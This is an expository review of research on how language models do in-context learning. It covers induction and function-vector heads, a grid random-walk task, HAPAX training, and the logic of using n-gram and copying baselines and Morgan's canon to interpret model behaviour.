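Olsson and colleagues claim that induction heads (the matching heads in induction circuits) may produce most in-context learning. They base this largely on a comparison of the model's average loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, where loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true token. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the true token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near its beginning. Induction heads formed during the same stretch of training.

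Many things change early in training, so the timing alone is weak evidence. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered some models so that an attention head could use the token before each position without help from an earlier layer. This lets a one-layer model form an induction circuit, which it normally can't. The altered one-layer models showed the same improvement in in-context learning, and deeper ones showed it earlier than usual.

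Olsson and colleagues also ran over 50,000 ablations. In small models with only attention layers, almost all of the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens came from induction heads. They considered the evidence only suggestive for small models that also had feed-forward layers, because in-context learning in these models could come from interactions between the two kinds of layer, which makes the effect of removing one head a poorer guide to its importance.

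For their larger models, which had up to 13 billion weights, they had no ablations and relied mainly on correlations and examples. One head in the largest model copied repeated random tokens but also matched more abstract patterns. Given lines that each followed one of four templates, such as a month and then an animal, it directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the matching template.

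Two of their findings suggest that the measure of in-context learning is odd. Disabling most of the other heads increased it, apparently because the model became worse at predicting tokens in its normal way, so copying could help more. The measure was also about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion weights, although larger models are generally much better at few-shot tasks.

### Heads that represent the task

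*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt average each head's output over many prompts for one task, then insert this average into the model as it processes prompts for the same task with shuffled answers. A head scores higher the more this raises the probability of the correct answer.

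In seven of 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights, no attention head was in both the top 2% by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. The two scores are still related. Function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads typically ranked just as high by function-vector score.

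Disabling the heads with the highest induction scores lowered few-shot accuracy, but this simple ablation is misleading because some of those heads also had high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test on 19 tasks while leaving the top function-vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads then lowered accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads did. Disabling function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still reduced accuracy substantially.

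The selection of heads somewhat favours this result. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers, but induction heads for where they attend in random text. They scored and tested the heads on different tasks, which removes only part of the function-vector heads' advantage. But the selection doesn't explain why disabling induction heads did no more harm than disabling random ones.

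The results were reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, this difference depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Olsson and colleagues' ablation results can therefore be correct for their own measure but a poor guide to few-shot learning. The few-shot results also depend on model size, since the two kinds of head had similar effects on accuracy in the smallest model.

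Induction heads could still be necessary earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, while none changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one. Disabling heads in a trained model can't test this, because any such help would have come during training.

### A walk on a grid of words

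An intervention can help when the usual score can't separate copying from something more sophisticated, as a dispute about a small word game shows. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words at random on a 4×4 grid and generated a random walk, which moves at each step to a word directly above, below, left or right of the current one. The prompt is the list of words visited, such as "apple bird milk sand", and the model must continue it. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights.

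The score, called rule-following accuracy, is the total probability the model gives to the current word's neighbours. If the neighbours of "apple" are "bird" and "house", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, it scores 0.8.

Park and colleagues also averaged the model's internal vectors for each word and plotted them along the two directions in which they differed most. After enough of the walk, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid, with neighbouring words close together. To measure this, the researchers added up the squared distances between the vectors h of all neighbouring words:

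E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², over neighbouring words i and j

This quantity reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid, and that this "allows the model to perform well".

In the ICLR 2026 blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) argues that a model can do the task without representing the grid, using only an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid, so any word that followed "apple" earlier is a valid answer when "apple" comes up again. A model that recalls only "apple bird" and gives "bird" a probability of 1 gets the same perfect accuracy score as a model that knows the whole grid.

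### When recall becomes possible

Park and colleagues had considered a similar explanation. Their "memorization solution" scores 1 if the current word has appeared before and 0 if it hasn't. For n words, chosen independently and equally often, the probability that a given word has appeared within l tokens is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

They found that this curve didn't match the model's accuracy on a ring of 50 words or a grid of 25, even when they required two earlier appearances instead of one. They took the mismatch as a sign that the model was doing something more interesting than copying.

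One can estimate how soon recall becomes possible on the 4×4 grid. In a long random walk, a word's share of the visits is proportional to its number of neighbours. The four corners have two neighbours each, the eight other edge words have three and the four central words have four, which makes 48 in total. A given corner therefore accounts for 2/48, or one step in 24. If the steps were independent, the probability that this corner was still unseen after 100 steps would be

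(23/24)^100 ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4%. The steps aren't independent, because a walk tends to stay in the same part of the grid for a while. Allowing for this raises the figure to roughly 6%, but after 300 steps it is well below 0.1%. Corners are also the hardest words to reach.

In Arditi's reproduction, Llama-3.1-8B took about 1,000 tokens to reach an accuracy of 0.90. This is much slower than perfect recall, so it is poor evidence that the model uses a better method. A model that had inferred the grid would probably do better than recall at the start, when some of the steps are still unseen. An imperfect copying circuit would also improve slowly if it needed several matches to outweigh what the model had learned about these words in training. The mismatch with Park and colleagues' baseline therefore rules out flawless copying after one or two appearances, but not an ordinary induction circuit.

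### Disabling heads during the walk

Arditi tested the explanation by ranking the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B on repeated random tokens and setting the output of the top-ranked ones to zero. There were separate rankings for induction heads and for previous-token heads, the other half of the circuit. The approximate accuracies are averages over 16 walks:

| Heads disabled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
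| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

The random heads came from outside the top 32 of both rankings, and their figure is an average over four sets. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 0.19, because a word has three neighbours on average.

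This is good evidence that the model depends on the circuit's heads to find valid neighbours. The comparison with random heads makes general damage a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the fragments of a word, so disabling them may disrupt far more than disabling random heads does. Unlike Yin and Steinhardt, Arditi also didn't set aside heads with high function-vector scores. With the top 32 induction heads disabled, accuracy still rose as the walk went on, so weaker copying heads or another mechanism must have contributed.

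The grid pattern in the model's internal vectors disappeared when Arditi disabled the top 32 previous-token heads. It survived when the top 32 induction heads were disabled, even though accuracy fell to 0.40, so the pattern alone is not enough to produce good predictions. The pattern may still be useful, since the disabled induction heads might have been the ones that used it.

### Getting a grid from mixed vectors

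Arditi suggests that the grid pattern is a by-product of copying. A previous-token head adds information about the previous word to the vector for the current one, and in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, the vector for "apple" becomes a mixture of "apple" and all its neighbours.

A toy model shows that mixing alone can produce the pattern. Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector of 4,096 numbers, then added to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors. The plotted vectors formed a shapeless cloud before this step and a clear 4×4 grid after it.

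Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and nearly of length 1 once scaled. If we treat both properties as exact, the squared distance between any two words is 2 before mixing. After mixing, a corner word's vector contains half of each neighbour's original vector, and the vector for the edge word beside it contains a third of the corner's. The squared distance between these two words falls to about 1.17, while the squared distance between opposite corners, which share no neighbours, rises to 3. Neighbours move closer together even though no component of the model represents the grid as a whole.

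The post acknowledges that simple mixing leaves out much of what a real model does. A real attention head transforms the vector it copies and can't pass on all of it, and a real model has many layers that further change the result. Previous-token heads work from the start of the walk, so simple mixing doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only after many tokens. The experiments also cover only the 4×4 grid, where copying is enough to succeed.

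### Does the model use the pattern?

A more direct test is to remove the grid pattern while leaving the attention heads intact. In the blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, jackransome found the three directions that accounted for most of the pattern across ten walks with the same word layout. Removing these directions from the model's internal vectors reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it nearly unchanged, at 89.7%.

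With the 32 strongest previous-token heads disabled, accuracy was 28%. Removing the pattern's grid directions as well lowered it to 20%, barely above chance. jackransome concludes that the pattern is only part of how these heads help the model.

However, three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost none of the information in these vectors, so removing them would be harmless in nearly any experiment. Three other directions along which the 16 words differ just as much would be a stricter control. An induction circuit also depends on information about which word came before each position, and if Arditi is right about mixing, that information creates the grid pattern. Removing the pattern could then hurt predictions by interfering with copying, even if the model never used the grid as a map.

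A model with a usable map should be able to apply it to other questions about the same grid. Lepori and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) by following a random walk with a few examples of a different task that depends on the same layout. They conclude that the representations are "largely inert", meaning the models can't use them for such tasks. The words' representations were also weaker in the examples than in the walk. This fits Arditi's account, in which the map is a by-product of copying and so would have no particular use elsewhere.

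"Inert" may be too strong a word for the pattern. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can solve this kind of problem if the prompt first demonstrates it on other grids or graphs. Each demonstration uses different words, so copying an answer from one would normally give a word that doesn't belong to the new graph. The models in Lepori and colleagues' test may therefore have had usable information about the layout but needed demonstrations to apply it to the task. The pattern would then be useful for some tasks, but this wouldn't show that the model needs it to continue a walk.

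### A step the walk has never taken

A better test of whether the model uses the grid to continue a walk would use a pair of words that have never occurred together but that the layout implies are neighbours. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), which studies how context changes a model's internal vectors, has a grid that would allow this test. Each place on the grid has several words, and the prompt shows one of them at random whenever the walk visits that place.

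Suppose one place has the words "apple" and "sand" and the place beside it has "car" and "milk". The walk has so far included "apple car", "apple milk" and "sand car", but never "sand milk". After "sand", an in-context bigram model gives "milk" a probability of zero. A model that has inferred that "apple" and "sand" belong to the same place can also infer that "milk" is possible. A good control is a word from a distant place that has appeared as often as "milk" and has also never followed "sand". If the model gives "milk" a much higher probability than the control word, it isn't relying on exact recall of pairs.

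Success would not rule out a looser kind of retrieval. "Apple" and "sand" have the same neighbours, so mixing would make their vectors similar, and an induction circuit that accepts approximate matches might then treat "apple milk" as a precedent for "sand milk". In that case the geometry would help the model make the prediction rather than being a mere by-product, so both sides of the dispute would be partly right.

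### Training without a reward for copying

Ablating a finished model can't show what it would have learned without copying. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) changed the training instead. Their method, HAPAX, named after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text, ignores the model's error on any token that forms a repeated pair with the token before it. In A B A C A B A, the last two tokens are excluded because the pairs A B and B A have already occurred. The model still receives these tokens as input, but it isn't trained to predict them.

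The researchers trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model from scratch, each with a billion weights, on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile. HAPAX excluded 31.7% of the tokens. Losing almost a third of the training signal might make any model worse at copying, so they also trained a control that excluded the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, they asked all three to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens:

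| Model | Correct continuations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% |
| Random tokens excluded | 93.5% |
| HAPAX | 13.3% |

The number of excluded tokens does not explain the reduction in copying. The HAPAX model later regained some of its ability to copy, but at the end of training (19,900 steps) its accuracy was still 66% below the ordinary model's. The experiment therefore tests what a model can learn when copying is greatly reduced but not eliminated.

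HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also penalises it. After the second A in A B A C, a copying circuit predicts B, but the next token is C, and this error counts towards the loss. HAPAX excludes only correct copies from the loss, so copying a pair can never help on the tokens that count and often hurts. Consistent with this, six of the ten heads in the HAPAX model that best match repeated sequences lower the probability of the token that followed the earlier occurrence, compared with two in the ordinary model.

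Earlier attempts to suppress the mechanism directly had failed. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending to a position one token further along. When they repeatedly reset the weights of induction heads in a smaller model, it ended up with about three times as many of these heads as usual. A low score for the usual attention pattern therefore does not prove that a model has stopped copying.

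### Tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt

The main test was 34 few-shot tasks in which the model must generate the answer, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". With five examples per prompt, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. If this ability were based on copying, the HAPAX model should have done far worse.

Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. A model can then score by repeating an answer it has seen. Şahin and colleagues ran the tests again with examples that never shared the correct answer, a control they call target exclusion. The ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the HAPAX model rose to 22.1%. The results by type of task, in per cent, show where the change comes from:

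| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, target excluded | HAPAX, target excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| General knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

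The ordinary model's score for classifying passages drops to nearly zero when it can't repeat an answer, so most of its apparent success on this task probably came from copying labels.

Target exclusion, however, favours a model that has learned to avoid repetition, because repeating an answer from the examples is always wrong. If a task has only two labels, "positive" and "negative", and the correct one is "positive", all five examples must be negative, so a model can get the right answer by choosing the label it hasn't seen. A larger HAPAX model with 2.8 billion weights was correct on 28.8% of the sentiment prompts with ordinary examples and 86.7% with the target excluded. Removing every example of the correct label would be unlikely to help so much unless the model was avoiding the label it had seen.

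The translation and word-form tasks are better evidence, because their answers rarely repeat and target exclusion hardly changes the scores. Over these 12 tasks, the HAPAX model averaged about 17% and the ordinary model 13%. The HAPAX model gave the right past tense 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model, and the right plural 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.9%. These abilities evidently don't need strong copying, and a tendency to repeat earlier answers may even impair them.

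Models do not need a sudden spread of induction heads before they can do this kind of few-shot learning. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads suddenly became strong induction heads early in training. Only one head became a strong induction head in the HAPAX model, and it developed gradually. Yet the two models' scores with the target excluded began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and disabling them reduced its accuracy. Weaker matching heads may also have helped.

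A stricter version of HAPAX, which also excluded pairs of similar tokens, left out 52.5% of the training tokens. Its copying accuracy was 89% below the ordinary model's, and its average on the 34 tasks was only 10.9%, or 12.8% with the target excluded. It still named capitals correctly 29.1% of the time, about as often as the ordinary model. Its lower average can't be attributed to the loss of copying alone, because it also lost much of its training signal.

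Most of these figures come from a single training run, with one random seed, for each one-billion-parameter model. Two more pairs of runs on different hardware showed similar trends, as did one pair of larger models, in which the HAPAX version averaged 25.2% with ordinary examples and the ordinary version 23.0%. The random-exclusion control stopped at 5,000 steps, so the final task scores cannot be compared with it. The tasks mostly require a model to recognise a relation learned in training, such as country to capital, and apply it to a new word. This is less demanding than the made-up-word task, which requires combining endings introduced in the prompt.

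### What the loss-based measure detects

HAPAX also helps explain why Olsson and colleagues' measure depends on induction heads while few-shot accuracy mostly doesn't. In the ordinary model, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens rose suddenly, as usual. In the HAPAX model, this difference got worse during training, so by this measure the model would have seemed to be losing its in-context learning even as it learned the few-shot tasks.

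Copying can dominate the measure because later tokens have more earlier text to repeat. As an invented example, suppose a model could copy 10% of tokens at position 50 and 40% at position 500, and that being able to copy a token lowered its loss by 1.4 on average. Loss would then be 0.3 × 1.4, or 0.42, lower at position 500, even if the model learned nothing else from the context. Olsson and colleagues observed a difference of about this size.

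Şahin and colleagues checked this by calculating the measure only from texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model's sudden rise then disappeared. Both it and the HAPAX model improved gradually, and their scores were statistically indistinguishable. The original measure does detect real use of context, but mostly the kind that an in-context n-gram model also makes.

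## What a baseline's success or failure allows one to conclude

In one sense, every language model is a lookup table. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length can receive only a finite number of prompts, and it assigns next-token probabilities to each. In principle, a table could list every prompt with its probabilities, and it would make exactly the same predictions as the model.

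For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 2,048, a table giving the output for every full-length prompt would need 50,000^2,048 rows, or roughly 10^9,623. One could also make a table of every sum for a pocket calculator that adds two numbers of up to eight digits, which would need 10^16 rows. Being able to describe the calculator with such a table does not show that it looks up sums.

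Calling a model an n-gram model is therefore uninformative unless the claim limits the table in some way. A limit on the order is easy to test, because a 5-gram model must make the same prediction after any two prompts that end in the same four tokens. The claim can also require that the probabilities come from counts in a particular corpus. A corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens has at most 1.4 trillion places where a context can end, so its counts leave nearly all of the 10^9,623 rows blank. The claim then depends on how the model fills those rows, such as by backoff. A limit on the table's size is also informative, because a model that can't store a separate row for every context has to treat many contexts alike.

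### Being able to represent an n-gram model

Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved that a transformer can reproduce any n-gram model exactly. They use the term for any model whose next-token probabilities depend only on the last n−1 tokens, wherever those probabilities come from. For a 4-gram model, their transformer uses three heads in one layer, each attending to just one of the last three tokens. These tokens select a row in a stored table of next-token probabilities. A transformer with three layers of one head each can do the same by copying tokens forward one position at a time. A single head in a single layer is also enough, but it needs components that are less standard.

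The proofs require attention that can ignore tokens completely, so they don't cover ordinary language models, whose attention gives every earlier token some weight. The table also makes the designs impractical for real text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the 4-gram version needs a final vector with one entry for each possible context, or about 10^14 entries, whereas the vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096. Svete and Cotterell point out that a shorter vector might be enough, but it might need numbers too precise for a real computer to store.

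Even without these limits, the theorem would not be evidence that a trained model uses n-gram statistics. It shows only that suitable weights exist, whatever a particular transformer has learned, and training may not find them. Svete and Cotterell say they don't suggest that practical models use their mechanisms. They also see "no canonical way" to tell from individual components whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model, because quite different designs give identical predictions.

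Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, tested whether training finds such weights. They generated two kinds of random n-gram sources. In the first, each context had its own unrelated probabilities. In the second, the probabilities depended on shared features of the tokens, so similar contexts had similar continuations. They trained transformers on 50,000 strings from each source and applied standard counting methods to the same strings.

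The table gives some results as KL divergence from the true source. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between a string's true probability and the probability the model gives it, so lower is better and zero means the two distributions match exactly.

| Contexts | n | Different tokens | Counting | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 6 | 16 | 50.35 | 86.38 |
| Similar contexts behave alike | 6 | 16 | 3.11 | 3.68 |
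| Similar contexts behave alike | 8 | 64 | 25.72 | 9.52 |
| Similar contexts behave alike | 12 | 256 | 89.90 | 33.99 |

Counting did much better than transformers when the contexts were unrelated, but much worse when contexts were long and similar ones behaved alike, because transformers could apply what they learned about one context to another. Transformers therefore learn arbitrary tables poorly in practice, although they can represent them in theory. Their advantage over counting didn't depend on attention. In the last three rows, a simpler neural network that took only the previous n−1 tokens as input beat both transformers and counting, with divergences of 1.63, 5.96 and 11.20.

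### Two arguments with a missing premise

Since theory can't establish which method a trained model uses, the case has to rest on what the model does. A common argument starts from equal scores:

1. The baseline scores as well as the model on a test.
2. The baseline only counts, copies or looks things up.
3. Therefore, the model only counts, copies or looks things up.

If a baseline matches a model's score, we can conclude that the model does no more than the baseline only if a more sophisticated method would have scored differently. On many tests it wouldn't, just as a child who has memorised the multiplication table and one who works out each product can both get full marks on it. Equal scores don't even require the same answers, since two methods that are each right on 80 of 100 questions may both be right on as few as 60. Unless we know that a more sophisticated method would have scored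 differently, we can conclude only that the model's score is no evidence that it does more than the baseline, though it may still do a great deal more.

The opposite argument starts from a model that beats the baseline:

1. The model succeeds on a test that the baseline fails.
2. A model that had learned the rule would succeed.
3. Therefore, the model has learned the rule.

If a model beats a baseline that had the same information, the model isn't relying on that baseline's method alone. This doesn't show that the model has the ability being tested, because another method might also succeed. On Şahin and colleagues' sentiment prompts, for example, a rule that copies labels from the examples fails when none of them has the correct label, but a model can succeed without reading the review by choosing the missing label.

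Suppose, for example, that a researcher initially gives copying a probability of 60%, some other shortcut 30% and the rule 10%. The model then passes a test that a copier would pass 5% of the time, and that a model using either the other shortcut or the rule would pass 90% of the time. Multiplying each initial probability by the chance of passing gives 0.03, 0.27 and 0.09, for a total of 0.39. Dividing each by that total puts copying at about 8%, the other shortcut at 69% and the rule at 23%. Passing is strong evidence against copying, but the rule is still unlikely because a model using the other shortcut was just as likely to pass.

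### Bigrams and English questions

An older dispute about how children learn grammar provides a test of the argument from equal scores. To turn "The lady who is there is eating" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, giving "Is the lady who is there eating?" Moving the first "is" gives the ungrammatical "Is the lady who there is eating?" The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children master facts of this kind before they hear relevant examples, and so must have some innate knowledge of grammar. Linguists call this argument the poverty of the stimulus.

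Reali and Christiansen (2005), in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, challenged the poverty of the stimulus argument with a bigram model. They took its counts from 10,705 utterances that adults had spoken to children aged 13 to 21 months, none of which was a question of this kind. Given the correct and incorrect versions of 100 such questions, the model chose the version with the more probable word pairs, which was the correct one in 96 cases. They concluded that speech to children contains enough indirect evidence to tell the two versions apart, and that the assumptions behind the argument may need reappraisal.

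A reader could easily go further and infer that children need nothing beyond word-pair statistics to learn the rule. Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, found out why this doesn't follow. They first repeated the experiment with 9,643 utterances from the same collection and their own 100 pairs of questions, and the bigram model got 87 right. They then looked at which word pairs had decided each choice. One of their examples compares "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" with "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?". The two versions differ in only three word pairs each (probabilities in hundred-thousandths):

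| Version | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | who is: 134.84 | is crying: 0.04 | crying hurt: 0.03 |
| Incorrect | who crying: 0.04 | crying is: 7.18 | is hurt: 0.03 |

Each probability is half the ordinary bigram estimate plus half the second word's share of the corpus. If a pair never occurs, only the second term remains, so "is crying" and "who crying" get the same value and cancel out, as do "crying hurt" and "is hurt". The comparison then depends only on "who is" and "crying is", and the correct version is about 19 times as probable because "who is" occurs in the corpus.

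All the correct versions contained "who is" or "that is", and one of these pairs accounted for 80 of the 87 successes. In the corpus, however, neither pair occurred in a relative clause, which is what makes these questions hard. All 12 cases of "who is" were in questions such as "Who is in there?", and all 23 of "that is" were in sentences such as "That is a rose." The bigram model succeeded because English happens to use "who" and "that" in relative clauses as well as in sentences like these.

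Kam and colleagues then changed the materials so that this accident no longer helped. In some pairs, both versions got the same score and the model couldn't decide. The last column adds half of these ties to the correct choices, which is what random guesses would give on average:

| Test | Correct | Incorrect | Tied | Correct with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the original | 87% | 13% | 0% | 87% |
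| Relative "who" and "that" marked as separate words | 18% | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| Relative "who" and "that" replaced with "the" | 18% | 37% | 45% | 40.5% |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35% | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| Dutch questions (40 pairs) | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% | 38.75% |

Only the results on the wagon questions suggest a useful cue. Of the 50 pairs the model could decide, it got 35 right. Guessing would do that well only about three times in a thousand if the pairs were independent. Kam and colleagues call this result a failure, which is fair if the standard is a child who has mastered the construction, but word pairs may still provide some help.

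The original result still helps in interpreting the test. Since a bigram model can choose correctly 96% of the time, a language model's success on the same questions would be almost no evidence that it had learned the grammar. Success on the questions with "does" would be better evidence, because the bigram model performs no better than chance on them. Kam and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't settle whether children hear enough evidence to learn the rule, since a larger corpus or a stronger statistical model might succeed. They recommend that anyone who claims that something was learned from data also identify what in the data made the learning possible.

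### Which explanation is simpler?

One could try to fill the gap in the argument from equal scores by appealing to simplicity. On this view, if a lookup explains a model's answers as well as anything more sophisticated does, we should prefer the lookup because it is simpler.

A lookup is simple only in its procedure. A programmer could explain in a few minutes how Liu and colleagues' ∞-gram search engine finds a match, but its index of 1.4 trillion tokens takes up about 10 terabytes. A neural model with 7 billion two-byte weights takes up 14 gigabytes, about one seven-hundredth as much. The lookup is therefore simpler if only the length of the procedure counts, but the neural model is much simpler if the information the procedure has to store counts too.

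The difference in size also limits how much of its training corpus such a model can store. Fourteen gigabytes comes to 0.08 bits for each of the 1.4 trillion tokens. The largest Llama-2 model's perplexity of 4.65 on the Pile corresponds to about 2.2 bits per token, so even with compression that good, 14 gigabytes would hold less than 4% of the corpus. That is still about 50 billion tokens, enough for many memorised passages, but the model can't be a lookup in everything it was trained on. Copying from the prompt needs no store beyond the prompt itself, so the appeal to simplicity is stronger for in-context n-grams and the copying heuristic than for corpus lookups.

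### A machine that has every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagines a machine that carries on an hour-long typed conversation by relying entirely on memory. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the person's second sentence, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on.

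The machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block considers it about as intelligent as a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour reveals this, not its internal process.

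Block also gives a more ordinary example, in which Jones, who knows little about chess, plays two grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other. He repeats each grandmaster's moves in the other game, so the two are really playing each other. Jones will always score exactly half the points, which isn't evidence of skill even though it would be a superb result for a beginner.

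These cases strengthen the objection to the argument from equal scores, because the machine and a person could score the same on every possible test of up to an hour and still work differently. They give less reason to suspect that real language models work by lookup. Block cites an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences per conversation. This gives 10^1,500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, which is enough for a claim about the concept of intelligence. But a claim about how a real model produces its answers has to take its size into account, and a 14-gigabyte file is far too small to store that many conversations.

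Block's machine also differs from a corpus lookup because it has a reply for every prompt, including prompts with words invented on the spot, so no test within its time limit could expose it. A corpus lookup has entries only for what people have written. Made-up words and random tokens force it to back off to short contexts, so diagnostic prompts that use them can distinguish it from a model that follows a rule.

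### Should the simpler process be the default?

Comparative psychologists, who study animal minds, have argued about a similar question for more than a century. A dog that opens a gate may understand the latch, or it may have found the right movement by trial and error. In the late nineteenth century, Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed never explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. This principle is known as Morgan's Canon. Fitzpatrick finds in *Against Morgan's Canon* that it still has a strong hold on the field despite various critiques.

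Supporters regard the canon as protection against wishful thinking. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* recommends it as a way to limit speculation and to avoid applying explanations of human behaviour to other animals. *The hidden side of animal cognition research* surveyed researchers in the field and found that over 70% considered the canon important for interpreting experiments, though many who commented further warned against applying it blindly. Mercado (2016) writes in *Interpretations without justification* that the dispute is often between learned associations and processes that seem more sophisticated, usually because adult humans have them. The dispute over whether a language model is copying or following a rule is much the same.

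Critics object to treating the simpler process as a statistical null hypothesis, the assumption that researchers keep until the data reject it. Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, argue that the experimental and mathematical setting of a statistical test justifies this treatment, and that "pseudo-null" hypotheses lack such a setting. For example, a researcher who randomly assigns patients to a drug or a placebo can calculate how large a difference chance alone would produce. No such calculation gives the probability that an animal learned by association, or that a language model copied.

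Another defence of the default is that it is worse to credit an animal with an ability it lacks than to miss one it has. Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, reply that a general preference for false negatives over false positives can't justify the default. Which error counts as the false positive depends on which hypothesis the researcher chose as the null, so the preference can't be the reason for that choice.

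Defaulting to the simpler explanation can also make a sophisticated one almost impossible to establish. Researchers can usually devise some simpler process that would produce the same behaviour, and *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* describes a tendency to reject higher-level explanations merely because nobody has ruled out every lower-level one. It is sensible to require researchers to rule out simple rivals before they claim that a model has learned a rule. But if the evidence fits both explanations equally well, failing to rule out copying gives no reason to believe that the model copied.

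Morgan's canon is more useful for language models with the qualification he added in 1903, that it doesn't exclude a higher process if there is already independent evidence that the animal has it. On the made-up-word task, the larger Qwen3 model ranked the correct new combination first on every prompt, while the Pythia models mostly preferred the copied form. If both passed a similar test that could also be passed by copying, copying would be a reasonable first guess for Pythia but not for Qwen3. The evidence has to come from a similar task, though, because SmolLM2 models that learned to follow definitions in one format did not always do so in another.

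### Designing an informative control

A good control makes the missing premises more plausible. It needs the same information as the model, because otherwise a difference in their scores may come from the information available to each rather than from how each used it. Researchers can lengthen the baseline's context or shorten the model's, and should also match their training text. For example, the learned reweighting of n-gram counts in *In-Context Language Learning* had the same training data as the transformer.

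Researchers also need to fix the baseline's rules before they look at the model's output. Nguyen's agreement figures are hard to interpret because he chose the closest rule for each prediction after seeing the prediction. If several rules are plausible, a researcher can write down how to choose among them from the context alone, for example "use the longest match that occurs at least ten times". The researcher can set the cut-off on one set of texts and test the baseline on another. The procedure for choosing is then part of the baseline, and its success is informative because it could have failed.

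The test must include enough cases on which the baseline and the supposed rule disagree. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and copying gives the right answer to 950 of them. A model that always copies will score 95%, and so will a model that applies the rule but gets one question in 20 wrong. On the remaining 50 questions, the copying model gets none right and the other gets about 47 or 48. The overall score hides this difference, so researchers should separately report the score on the cases where the baseline and the rule disagree.

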